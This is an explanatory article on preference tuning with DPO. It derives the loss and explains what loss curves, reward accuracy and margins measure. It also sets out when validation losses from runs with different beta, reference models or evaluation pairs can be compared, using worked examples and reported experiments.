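# Measuring learning progress in preference-tuned language models: loss curves and downstream metrics

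## What is preference tuning, and what does its loss measure?

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers, and a judgement of which answer is better. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards answers like the preferred ones and away from answers like the others. Developers use preference tuning to make assistants more helpful or safer, or to improve a particular skill such as summarising. They use it partly because people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

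As in most machine learning, the training software lowers a number called the loss and plots it at each step. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that most of the evidence covers, the loss measures something much narrower than whether the model is getting better. This is easiest to see by deriving the formula.

### The pairs and the starting model

A language model builds an answer from tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability based on the preceding text. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. These products are tiny, so researchers use natural logarithms instead. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. It is negative, and usually more negative for longer answers. A model viewed as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt is called a policy, a term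 from reinforcement learning.

Before preference tuning, developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers. This supervised stage teaches it to follow instructions, as Nathan Lambert explains in his course on the subject. Developers then freeze one copy of the resulting model, called the reference model, and tune the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recommended using the model that wrote the answers in the preference pairs as the reference model. They had no such model for their dialogue experiments, so they made a substitute by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the chosen answers.

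Each preference pair has a chosen and a rejected answer, and the labels need not come from people. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used human labels on 170,000 conversations collected by Anthropic, each ending in two replies. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, that most popular data sets now use a strong model as the judge, and that UltraFeedback was the first prominent example. Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs whose chosen answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and whose rejected answers came from a related model with 0.6 billion. A policy that fits those pairs perfectly has learned to tell a large model's writing from a small one's, which overlaps with judging quality, presumably a lot, but is not the same.

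### From choices to a loss

A label records only that someone, or some model, preferred one answer. Turning it into a training signal takes an assumption about how such choices come about, and DPO borrows one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden score r, its reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B is

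P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. Elo ratings in chess amount to fitting a closely related model one game at a time, according to *Conclusion*, the final chapter of Stanford's textbook on learning from preferences. Whether the model suits answers as well as players is less obvious. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) pointed out that nobody had explained why a model of repeated games should work when judges compare only a few of the possible pairs of answers. They supplied a theoretical foundation for reward models trained this way.

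The second ingredient is a statement of what tuning should achieve. Rafailov and colleagues took theirs from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, which trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then tunes the policy to score well on it. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another: take answers that the policy generates, and average the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of leaving the reference model. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

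DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short.

1. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own answers y, so they combine into the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β.

2. That is the average log-ratio between π(y) and the quantity π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), the reference model reweighted by reward. The reweighted values do not sum to 1, so divide them by their total, Z. What remains to minimise is a KL divergence, minus log Z, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

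3. Solve that for the reward: r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. An optimal policy therefore implies a reward for every answer, namely β times a log-ratio, plus a constant.

4. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which no computer can carry out. But it depends only on the prompt, and both answers in a pair share a prompt. In the difference r(chosen) − r(rejected) that the Bradley–Terry model needs, the constant cancels.

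What survives is β multiplied by a quantity called the margin, Δ:

Δ = [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)].

Put the policy in training where π_opt stood, and the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice becomes σ(βΔ). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over pairs:

loss = −log σ(βΔ) = log(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

The margin Δ is how much tuning has raised the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and the loss depends only on the scaled margin βΔ.

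In this derivation, β has its usual meaning as the strength of the KL penalty. If one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, β = 1 multiplies its relative odds by e, about 2.7, while β = 0.1 multiplies them by e^10, about 22,000. A small β therefore permits much stronger reweighting. Kruzhilov (2026) notes in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that if judges are noisy, β stands for the KL coefficient divided by the scale of their noise. The loss depends only on this ratio, so preference pairs cannot separate the two. All of this describes the optimum, and a real run may stop well short of it.

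### One pair, worked through

Take a prompt whose chosen answer is longer than its rejected one, with these invented log-probabilities:

| | Reference model | Policy after some tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −50 | −51 | −1 |
| Rejected answer | −42 | −47 | −5 |

The margin is Δ = −1 − (−5) = 4. With β = 0.1, a common default, the scaled margin is 0.4. The implied probability of the judge's choice is σ(0.4) ≈ 0.599, so the loss is −log 0.599 = 0.513. If the margin were −4, the loss would be 0.913.

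Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so this pair counts as a success. Yet the rejected answer's log-probability under the policy is still 4 higher than the chosen one's, which makes it about 55 times as probable. Reward accuracy depends on the change since the start of tuning, not on which answer is now more probable. Descriptions of the metric are often imprecise about this. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of the company's training service, defines accuracy as how often the model prefers the chosen response, which is true only if preference is measured by the implied reward.

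The chosen answer also became less probable. The loss fell anyway, because the rejected answer lost more.

At the first step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and Δ = 0 for every pair. The scaled margin βΔ is then also zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693, regardless of β, the size of the model, the data or the quality of the starting point. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) observes that when DPO is repeated in rounds, with a new reference model each time, the scaled margin returns to zero at the start of each round, however large the gap in quality between the two answers.

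A DPO loss curve starts at 0.693 as long as tuning starts from the reference model. This is the default in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, though users can supply a different reference model. Apart from the effects of rounding and averaging the first few steps, a different starting value therefore points to an unusual reference model or a fault in the set-up. A reward accuracy of 0 at the first step is normal because no margin is positive yet.

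Log 2 is also the loss of a coin flip. Kruzhilov shows that log 2 minus the loss is the logarithm of how much more probable the observed choice is under the policy than under a coin flip. Exponentiating the negative loss gives a more readable number, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the judge's choices. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to a mean probability of 50%, and a loss of 0.547 to 58%.

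### What the dashboard plots

Training software logs several quantities besides the loss, all computed from the same four log-probabilities. The table gives the names TRL uses, with values for the invented pair and for a real run. That run trained Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on UltraFeedback. Its values are averages over pairs kept out of training, so its loss in the table is a validation loss.

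| Logged quantity | Meaning | Invented pair | Real run, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss | −log σ(βΔ) | 0.513 | 0.547 |
| rewards/chosen | β × change in the chosen answer's log-probability | −0.1 | −0.861 |
| rewards/rejected | β × change in the rejected answer's log-probability | −0.5 | −1.525 |
| rewards/margins | chosen reward minus rejected reward, which is βΔ | 0.4 | 0.664 |
| rewards/accuracies | share of pairs with a positive margin | 1 | 0.742 |

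The word "reward" is misleading here because no judge or reward model has scored the answers. A chosen reward of −0.861 means that tuning made the chosen answers less probable on average than they were under the reference model, but it doesn't measure their quality. This is common. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected answers, without making the chosen ones more likely. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows the same pattern in a tuning run of a small Olmo model, where the margin widens while the chosen answers' log-probability drifts down.

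Metrics barely change early in a run. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* shows a dashboard from step 50, about 8% of the way through training. The loss is 0.684, less than 0.01 below its starting value, and the accuracy is 0.569 (145 of 255 pairs). Both rewards are still slightly positive.

Reward accuracy can also be high when the loss is poor. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so for a given policy it is the same for any positive β, as *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) points out. The loss also depends on the size of the margin. Raising a pair's scaled margin from 6 to 10 barely lowers the loss, while a pair at −3 has a loss of 3.05, and each further unit in the wrong direction adds about one more. For Zephyr 7B β, an influential chat model from 2023, Hugging Face recorded a reward accuracy of 78% on held-out pairs and an average scaled margin of 3.80, but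 the validation loss was 0.750, worse than the 0.693 it started from. A few confident mistakes can produce this pattern. For example, three pairs at +6 and one at −3 have an average scaled margin of 3.75, an accuracy of 75% and a loss of 0.764.

The same asymmetry applies to training. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, weighting each pair by σ(−βΔ). The weight is ½ at the start, approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, and falls towards 0 once the margin is large. They considered this weighting essential. A simpler method that raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without the weighting produced summaries that degenerated into one word repeated over and over.

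### Three meanings of progress

Progress in a preference-tuning run can mean that the policy fits the preference pairs better, that it has moved further from the reference model, or that it writes better answers.

The loss, the reward accuracy and the margin all measure how well the policy fits the preference data. They are computed on a fixed set of answers, usually written by other models or by an earlier version of the policy, so the policy generates no text in the process. Probabilities over all answers must sum to 1, so when the chosen and the rejected answer both become less probable, as in the invented pair, some other answers become more probable, but the loss can't be used to tell which.

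KL divergence captures how far tuning has moved the policy from the reference model, because it averages over what the policy itself would write. Researchers report it per token or per answer, and they have to estimate it from samples. Movement is neither good nor bad in itself, but tuning can't change the model's behaviour without it.

Judging the quality of answers requires a human or a model to read them. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tuned model's answer to a comparison answer. Task benchmark scores also measure quality, and such measures are called downstream metrics.

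From the start, Rafailov and colleagues kept these meanings separate. In a toy task, writing positive film reviews, a classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs. They argued that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily an improvement if the divergence is much higher. For summaries and dialogue, where no true reward exists, they used win rates judged by GPT-4. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time. They did not use the DPO loss to rank the methods.

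Later runs show that validation loss can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. Zephyr 7B β's validation loss ended above its starting value, but the model had a win rate of 90.6% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges answers to everyday instructions, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*. That figure does not separate DPO's contribution from that of the supervised stage, but it does show that a model with a poor loss can be a good assistant. Kruzhilov tuned one 4-billion-parameter model twice on UltraFeedback, with different settings of β and the learning rate. The validation losses ended at 0.521 and 0.522, but one policy had moved about three times as far from the reference model as the other, and their win rates differed by about 14 percentage points.

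## When can two loss values be compared?

A validation loss depends on the policy and on how the policy is scored, so two losses are fully comparable when the scoring choices match. These choices are the formula, β, the reference model, the evaluation pairs, the length at which the software truncates long texts, the amount of label smoothing (an allowance for wrong labels), and whether the software sums or averages an answer's token log-probabilities.

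*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* compares learning rates and values of β on five sizes of the Qwen3 model. The researchers scored every trained model on the same 1,300 held-out pairs, with label smoothing off and each prompt and answer limited to 4,096 tokens combined. A difference in loss between two models of the same size and β can come only from the policies. If β differs, the difference can also come from the loss formula, which includes β, and if model size differs, it can also come from the reference model, because each size has its own.

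The runs can differ in learning rate, batch size, random seed and number of steps, because these affect which policy a run produces but not how that policy is scored. If everything else matches, a lower validation loss shows that the policy fits the held-out pairs better, but not that it writes better answers.

A small gap between two validation losses may be noise. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs at β = 0.01, the validation loss averaged over four seeds was 0.5204 after five epochs (passes through the training data), 0.5235 half an epoch later and 0.5210 after six. A gap of 0.003 between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The choice of held-out pairs also adds noise. For example, if the losses on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average over 1,300 pairs has a standard error of about 0.011. Much of this noise cancels when both policies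 are evaluated on the same pairs, because a pair that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Averaging the pair-by-pair differences is therefore better than comparing two separate averages.

### One policy, six losses

The rows below use the invented pair from earlier, which has a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.513 at β = 0.1. The policy is the same in every row, and only the scoring changes.

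| Scoring | Loss |
|---|---|
| As before | 0.513 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.673 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.127 |
| Label smoothing of 10% | 0.553 |
| Log-probabilities averaged per token (answers of 25 and 20 tokens) | 0.683 |
| A reference model that gives the chosen answer −46 and the rejected one −44 | 0.798 |

Shrinking β moves the loss towards log 2, whatever the policy has learned. The loss rises if the pair's margin is positive, but on a pair with a margin of −4 it falls from 2.127 at β = 0.5 to 0.713 at β = 0.01.

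Label smoothing replaces a pair's loss with a weighted average of that loss and the loss the pair would have if its labels were swapped, here 0.9 × 0.513 + 0.1 × 0.913. It also raises the lowest value the loss can reach. At the first step both losses equal log 2, so their average does too, and a reader can't tell from the starting value whether a run used label smoothing.

Averaging per token reduces the margin from 4 to 0.21, because it divides the chosen answer's change of −1 by its 25 tokens and the rejected answer's change of −5 by its 20 tokens. SimPO, a tuning method without a reference model, averages log-probabilities this way.

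The effect of truncation depends on the texts. If two solutions to a maths problem differ only in the last line and the software cuts that line off, the remaining texts are identical. The margin is then zero, and the loss stays at log 2 however well the policy has learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* used a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 4,096 for its UltraFeedback runs, which is another reason not to compare those losses with the others.

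### Changing the reference model

The last row of the table has the worst loss because its reference model is better. The original reference model put the chosen answer 8 below the rejected one, and the new one puts it only 2 below. The policy puts it 4 below, which is better than the original reference model but worse than the new one. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference model's contribution as a constant offset for each pair, which moves the pair along the sigmoid before the policy has learned anything.

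Some methods, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) groups as dynamic-reference DPO, change the reference model on purpose. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) studies one version, in which the software copies the policy into the reference model at regular intervals. Each copy returns the loss to log 2, its value at the start of a run, without changing the policy. The loss curve is therefore a sawtooth, and its height reflects only what the policy has learned since the last copy. In another version, the software blends the policy into the reference model at every step. This keeps the two models close, so the loss can stay near log 2 while the policy changes a lot.

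Neither pattern is a sign of failure. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model, copying the policy into the reference model every 512 steps. In both dialogue and summarisation, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a model tuned with ordinary DPO by a statistically significant margin.

A run can also start above log 2. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tuned a model once, then tuned the original model again with the first result as the reference model. At the start of the second run, the policy favors the preferred response less strongly than the reference model does on every pair that the first run improved. The invented pair would start at a margin of −4 and a loss of 0.913. When the second run matched the first on that pair, its loss would have fallen only to 0.693, the value at which an ordinary run begins. Yet the method raised length-controlled win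 rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points on average.

When two policies' losses were computed with different reference models, the policies can still be compared by scoring both against the same reference model or by using ranking accuracy. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, so it doesn't involve a reference model.

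### Changing the pairs

Changing the evaluation pairs changes how hard the test is, partly because judges disagree more on some pairs than on others. If judges split 75 to 25 on every pair, the lowest possible average loss is 0.562, and if they split 90 to 10, it is 0.325. Kruzhilov's runs with one 4-billion-parameter model ended with losses near 0.52 on UltraFeedback and near 0.58 on HelpSteer3, another preference data set, but we can't tell from those two losses which run went better.

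Difficulty also affects how quickly the loss falls. In an early demonstration, *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B a series of personas, such as agreeableness. The model had to answer Yes to statements that fit the persona and No to statements that didn't. For each persona, the paper measured distinguishability, or how far apart the model's internal representations of the fitting and non-fitting statements were. Across five personas, training and test loss both fell faster the more distinguishable the statements were. Repeating the experiment with Mistral-7B gave the same result.

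When a model was trained on two personas together, the loss on one could fall well ahead of the loss on the other. A single average would hide that the model had barely begun to learn the second. When the labels were reversed to teach the opposite of each persona, the loss fell faster for a model already tuned with DPO on the original labels than for an untuned one. A steep curve can therefore mean that the pairs are easy to separate, even when the labels teach the opposite of what the developers want. Every answer was a single word, which made the task much simpler than learning from ordinary preference data, but there is little reason to expect longer answers to remove the effect.

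The final training losses of a one-epoch run and a three-epoch run are not comparable, because repeated epochs change what the training loss measures. During the first epoch, each batch is new to the policy, and the software computes the loss before updating on it. Apart from noise, the training loss is then close to a validation loss, provided the training and held-out pairs are alike. From the second epoch on, the policy has already trained on the pairs and can lower their loss by memorising which answer won. Im and Li trained for one epoch to avoid overfitting, but more epochs are not always harmful. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs at β = 0.01, the validation loss fell from 0.554 after one epoch to 0.520 after five. Detecting such an improvement requires held-out pairs.

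### What the loss can compare across β

The standard loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the model σ(βΔ), so it measures how well that model predicts the judge's choices. Losses on the same pairs are therefore comparable even if the runs were trained differently. For example, a run with β = 0.1 and a validation loss of 0.55 predicts the labels better than a run with β = 0.01 and a loss of 0.60 on the same pairs. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the labels is 57.7% for the first run and 54.9% for the second.

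Kruzhilov concludes that neither training nor validation loss can be used to compare runs across β. He is right for his purposes of choosing β and detecting how far a policy has moved, since runs with equal losses can have very different policies. But his conclusion is too strong for comparing how well runs predict labels, because the loss is the negative log-likelihood of those labels, as his own derivation shows.

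Even when used to compare forecasts, the raw loss reflects both ordering and scale. Ordering is whether the margins rank the pairs correctly, with large positive margins on the pairs that the policy gets right. Scale is whether the probabilities are too extreme or too close to 50%. A run with a very small β can rank pairs well and still have a loss near log 2, because σ(βΔ) stays close to 50%.

Kruzhilov avoids this problem by computing a validation loss with β = 1 for every run, using the gap between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses instead of the margin. This puts all runs on the same scale, but the scale is not well chosen. The values in his HelpSteer3 runs were between 9.9 and 13.9, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip.

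### Separating ranking from scale

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier's loss into calibration error, which comes from overconfidence or underconfidence, and refinement error, which comes from failing to tell the classes apart. Temperature scaling, which rescales all the predictions by one fitted constant, can separate the two because it reduces calibration error without changing refinement error or accuracy. The experiments covered image and tabular data. The derivation below applies this idea to DPO margins and has not been tested.

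1. For each run, save the margin Δ of every held-out pair.
2. Find the constant c, zero or greater, that minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−cΔ)).
3. Compare the runs by that minimum, the fitted loss.

The β used in training no longer enters the scoring. If all of a run's margins doubled, the best c would halve and the fitted loss would stay the same. The average loss is convex in c, so a simple search finds the minimum. The fit doesn't need a second constant to shift the predictions up or down, because swapping the two answers must turn a forecast of 70% into one of 30%.

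Here are three invented runs, each scored on the same ten pairs:

| Run | β | Margins | Raw loss | Reward accuracy | Best c | Fitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | eight at +10, two at −10 | 0.664 | 80% | 0.139 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.1 | seven at +10, three at −10 | 0.613 | 70% | 0.085 | 0.611 |
| C | 0.01 | eight at +10, two at −2 | 0.656 | 80% | 0.337 | 0.244 |

Run B has the lowest raw loss but ranks the pairs least accurately. Its β happens to suit its margins, so fitting c barely lowers its loss. Runs A and C were far too underconfident, so fitting c lowers their losses more. After fitting, C has the lowest loss, followed by A and then B.

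If the average margin is negative, the best c is zero and the fitted loss is log 2, even if most margins are positive. If every margin is positive, c grows without bound and the fitted loss goes to zero, so the held-out set must be large enough to include some pairs the model ranks incorrectly. A single constant can't correct every distortion, so the fitted loss is only an estimate of ranking ability.

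The same reasoning applies to Zephyr 7B β, whose validation loss of 0.750 was worse than a coin flip's although its reward accuracy was 78%. A forecaster who looked only at the sign of each of Zephyr's margins and gave the favoured answer a 78% probability would have a loss of about 0.527. At least 0.22 of Zephyr's loss was therefore miscalibration, which a better conversion of margins into probabilities would remove without changing the model.

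Reward accuracy avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on the signs of the margins, which β can't change for a fixed policy. Training again with a new β produces a new policy, which may rank the pairs differently. However, accuracy counts a pair with a margin of +0.01 as much as one at +100, so runs A and C tie at 80% even though C's mistakes are much milder. Accuracy is also fairly imprecise on small held-out sets. At 70% on 1,300 pairs, its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

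Computing a validation loss requires only the saved models and the preference pairs, so anyone who has kept both can fix most invalid comparisons by recomputing the losses.

| What differs between the runs | What stays comparable, or how to restore it |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, batch size, seed, number of steps | Validation loss, as a measure of fit to the held-out pairs |
| Number of epochs | Validation loss, but not training loss after the first epoch |
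| β | Raw loss as a score for predicting labels; fitted loss and reward accuracy for ranking |
| Reference model | Ranking accuracy; the loss after scoring both policies against one reference model |
| Evaluation pairs or truncation | Nothing until both policies face the same pairs, cut in the same way |
| Label smoothing | Reward accuracy; the loss after scoring again without smoothing |
| Formula or treatment of answer length | The loss after scoring both policies with one formula, as a measure of label prediction only |

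## Why can runs with different β have the same loss but behave differently?

The DPO loss depends on the margin Δ only through the product βΔ, so doubling β and halving Δ leaves the loss unchanged. A pair with a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a pair with a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both have a scaled margin of 1 and a loss of log(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.313. But the policies are very different, because tuning has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by e^100 in the first run and by e^50 in the second.

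For any positive number c, a margin of Δ/c at cβ gives the same loss as a margin of Δ at β. On a chart of β against Δ, points with equal loss lie on a curve where βΔ is constant, so the loss alone doesn't determine where on the curve a run is. Kruzhilov points out that this holds for every method whose loss depends only on βΔ, including DPO with label smoothing.

The logged margin doesn't distinguish the two pairs because it is already multiplied by β, so the dashboard would show 1.0 for both. Dividing it by β recovers the unscaled margins of 100 and 50. This takes almost no effort and is worth doing whenever runs with different β are compared.

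### Why a small β keeps the loss near log 2

When the scaled margin βΔ is small, the loss is close to log 2 − βΔ/2. In one of Kruzhilov's runs on HelpSteer3, with β = 0.0005, the average margin Δ on held-out pairs reached 16.2. This made the average scaled margin about 0.008 and the loss about 0.689, only 0.004 below its starting value. But a margin of 16.2 means tuning raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of about 11 million. When β is tiny, a flat loss curve near 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned nothing.

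A smaller β pulls the loss towards log 2, lowering it on pairs with a negative margin and raising it on pairs with a positive one, so the average loss over many pairs can go either up or down. Of the four pairs that illustrated Zephyr's poor validation loss, three have a scaled margin of +6 and one has −3, giving an average loss of 0.764. Scoring the same policy with half the β changes the scaled margins to +3 and −1.5 and lowers the average loss to 0.462.

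So β doesn't bias the comparison in a fixed direction. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports a search for the learning rate and β with the lowest validation loss. The search covered β from 0.01 to 1, and the selected values for the four Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were between 0.011 and 0.064. If a large β simply lowered the loss, the selected values would have been close to 1.

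Kruzhilov found a clear case in which the loss ranked runs in the wrong order. He trained a model on HelpSteer3 at several values of β, using a corrected objective that also works at β = 0. The run with β = 0.015 had the lowest standard validation loss, although it had learned the least. The run with β = 0 was one of the two that learned most aggressively, but its standard validation loss stayed at exactly log 2 because βΔ is zero for every margin Δ.

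### Runs with matching losses

Kruzhilov produced runs with the same loss and different policies by giving the smaller β a proportionally larger learning rate. His main comparison tuned Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback for six epochs, with four seeds per setting. One setting had β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other had β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005, so the product of β and the learning rate was 10^(−5) in both. He estimated the KL divergence using eight sampled answers to each of 256 held-out prompts.

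| Epoch | Validation loss, β = 0.01 | Validation loss, β = 0.02 | KL per token, β = 0.01 | KL per token, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5727 | 0.5662 | 0.466 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.5539 | 0.5520 | 0.484 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.5357 | 0.5373 | 0.622 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.5216 | 0.5245 | 0.706 | 0.226 |
| 6 | 0.5210 | 0.5219 | 0.814 | 0.278 |

From the end of the first epoch onward, the two losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other, while the KL divergences differed by a factor of 2.9 to 4.1. A KL divergence of 0.814 per token means a typical token in the policy's own answers was about 2.3 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, compared with about 1.3 times at 0.278.

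The answers also differed in quality. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compared each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer or shorter answers, was about 48.6% at β = 0.01 and 62.4% at β = 0.02. The unadjusted rates were 41.5% and 61.4%, so length accounts for about 6 points of the 20-point unadjusted gap. The gap was much smaller on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. Under strict marking, the policies satisfied 78.2% of the prompts at β = 0.01 and 79.8% at β = 0.02.

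Kruzhilov repeated the exercise with other models and data, using one seed each. The last two rows use HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human-labelled conversations.

| Data and model | β | Learning rate | Final validation loss | Final KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.5826 | 0.085 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.5847 | 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.6624 | 0.721 |
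| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.6591 | 0.116 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.6607 | 4.056 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.6593 | 1.325 |

On HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differ about tenfold, but that ratio is imprecise because the policy with β = 0.1 had barely changed. Its estimated KL divergence after one epoch was negative, which must be sampling noise because the true value can't be negative.

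The Ministral-3B losses look close partly because neither run moved far from the starting loss of log 2. Both losses fell by only about 0.03, so the final gap of 0.003 is about a tenth of the total decrease. In the main UltraFeedback comparison, the gap was about half a per cent of the total decrease.

The HH-RLHF runs ended with similar validation losses, but their loss curves differed. After one epoch, the loss was 0.642 at β = 0.005 and 0.671 at β = 0.015, so the run with the smaller β had fallen more than twice as far from log 2. Its loss reached 0.634 after the second epoch and then rose to 0.661, which brought it close to the other run's loss. The final training losses were still far apart, at 0.62 and 0.53.

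Equal losses don't determine how much the KL divergences should differ. For small changes in a fixed direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so doubling the margin would roughly quadruple the divergence and tripling the margin would multiply it by about nine. The KL ratios for the main UltraFeedback runs (2.9 to 4.1) and the Ministral-3B runs (6.2 to 8.0) are roughly in that range. The HH-RLHF ratio was only 1.8 to 3.1, but those policies had moved much too far for the small-change approximation to apply.

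In all four comparisons, the run with the smaller β ended further from the reference model. This agrees with the usual interpretation of β as how strongly training penalizes moving away from that model. *SP^2DPO* (2026) instead associates smaller values with softer updates and tighter anchoring to the reference model. A smaller β does soften the updates if the learning rate stays the same, but here the larger learning rate offset this.

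### Why matching the learning rate is not enough

Kruzhilov's explanation for the matching curves starts with a single pair and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. One step then raises the margin by approximately

learning rate × β × g² × σ(−βΔ),

where g measures how sensitive the pair's margin is to the model's parameters. At the start, σ(−βΔ) is ½ for both runs. If they have the same learning rate times β, their margins therefore grow equally fast. But the loss depends on βΔ, which grows twice as fast in the run with twice the β, so that run's loss should fall faster at first. This is what happened on UltraFeedback. After half an epoch, the loss was lower at β = 0.02, although the policy with β = 0.01 had already moved three times as far.

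The run with the smaller β must then catch up. As the scaled margin grows, σ(−βΔ) shrinks, so the run with the larger β slows down first. Kruzhilov adds that a run effectively stops when its steps become too small to stand out from training noise. If the learning rate times β is the same for both runs, they reach that point at the same scaled margin and therefore the same loss.

The argument depends heavily on the noise. If there is none and g stays constant, treating the steps as continuous gives

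βΔ + e^(βΔ) − 1 = βK,

where K grows during training and is the same for both runs. The run with twice the β then stays ahead indefinitely, and the gap between the scaled margins levels off at about 0.7. So an equal product of learning rate and β gives equal losses only if both runs get close to a shared stopping point.

The assumption about g also fails in real training, because g changes as the model changes. When the model takes a step on a batch of pairs, each pair's margin changes partly because of the other pairs' gradients, by an amount that depends on how the gradients align. Kruzhilov therefore treats the result as an approximation that several of his runs followed, not as a general law.

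His account of the exception is less convincing. He attributes the HH-RLHF mismatch to noisy data, large movements, the threefold difference in β and an early gap that six epochs were too few to close. But his model predicts that the run with the larger β leads early on, whereas on HH-RLHF the run with the smaller β had the lower validation loss at each of the first five checkpoints, so slow catching up can't be the reason. A change in the sensitivity g seems more likely. In a separate set of HH-RLHF runs, he estimated that g grew more during training than it did on HelpSteer3. A run with a learning rate of 0.003 that had already moved a long way could have gained the most from that growth, though he did not test this.

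### Taking β out of the loss

Kruzhilov proposes a corrected loss, which he calls the normalised or centred-softplus loss:

corrected loss = (loss − log 2) / β.

Subtracting log 2 makes the curve start at zero for every β. Dividing by β then puts the value on the scale of the margin itself. For a given β, neither operation changes which of two policies has the lower loss, so the minimiser stays the same.

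What happens for small β follows from expanding the standard loss:

log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) = log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8 − …

After the correction, the loss becomes −Δ/2 + βΔ²/8 − …, which reduces to −Δ/2 as β goes to zero. In that limit, the standard loss is flat at log 2, but the corrected loss falls by half a unit for every unit of margin. The corrected loss can therefore be used to train with β = 0, but the pressure to increase the margin never weakens as the margin grows. In Kruzhilov's runs, training was less stable at β = 0 than at any positive value.

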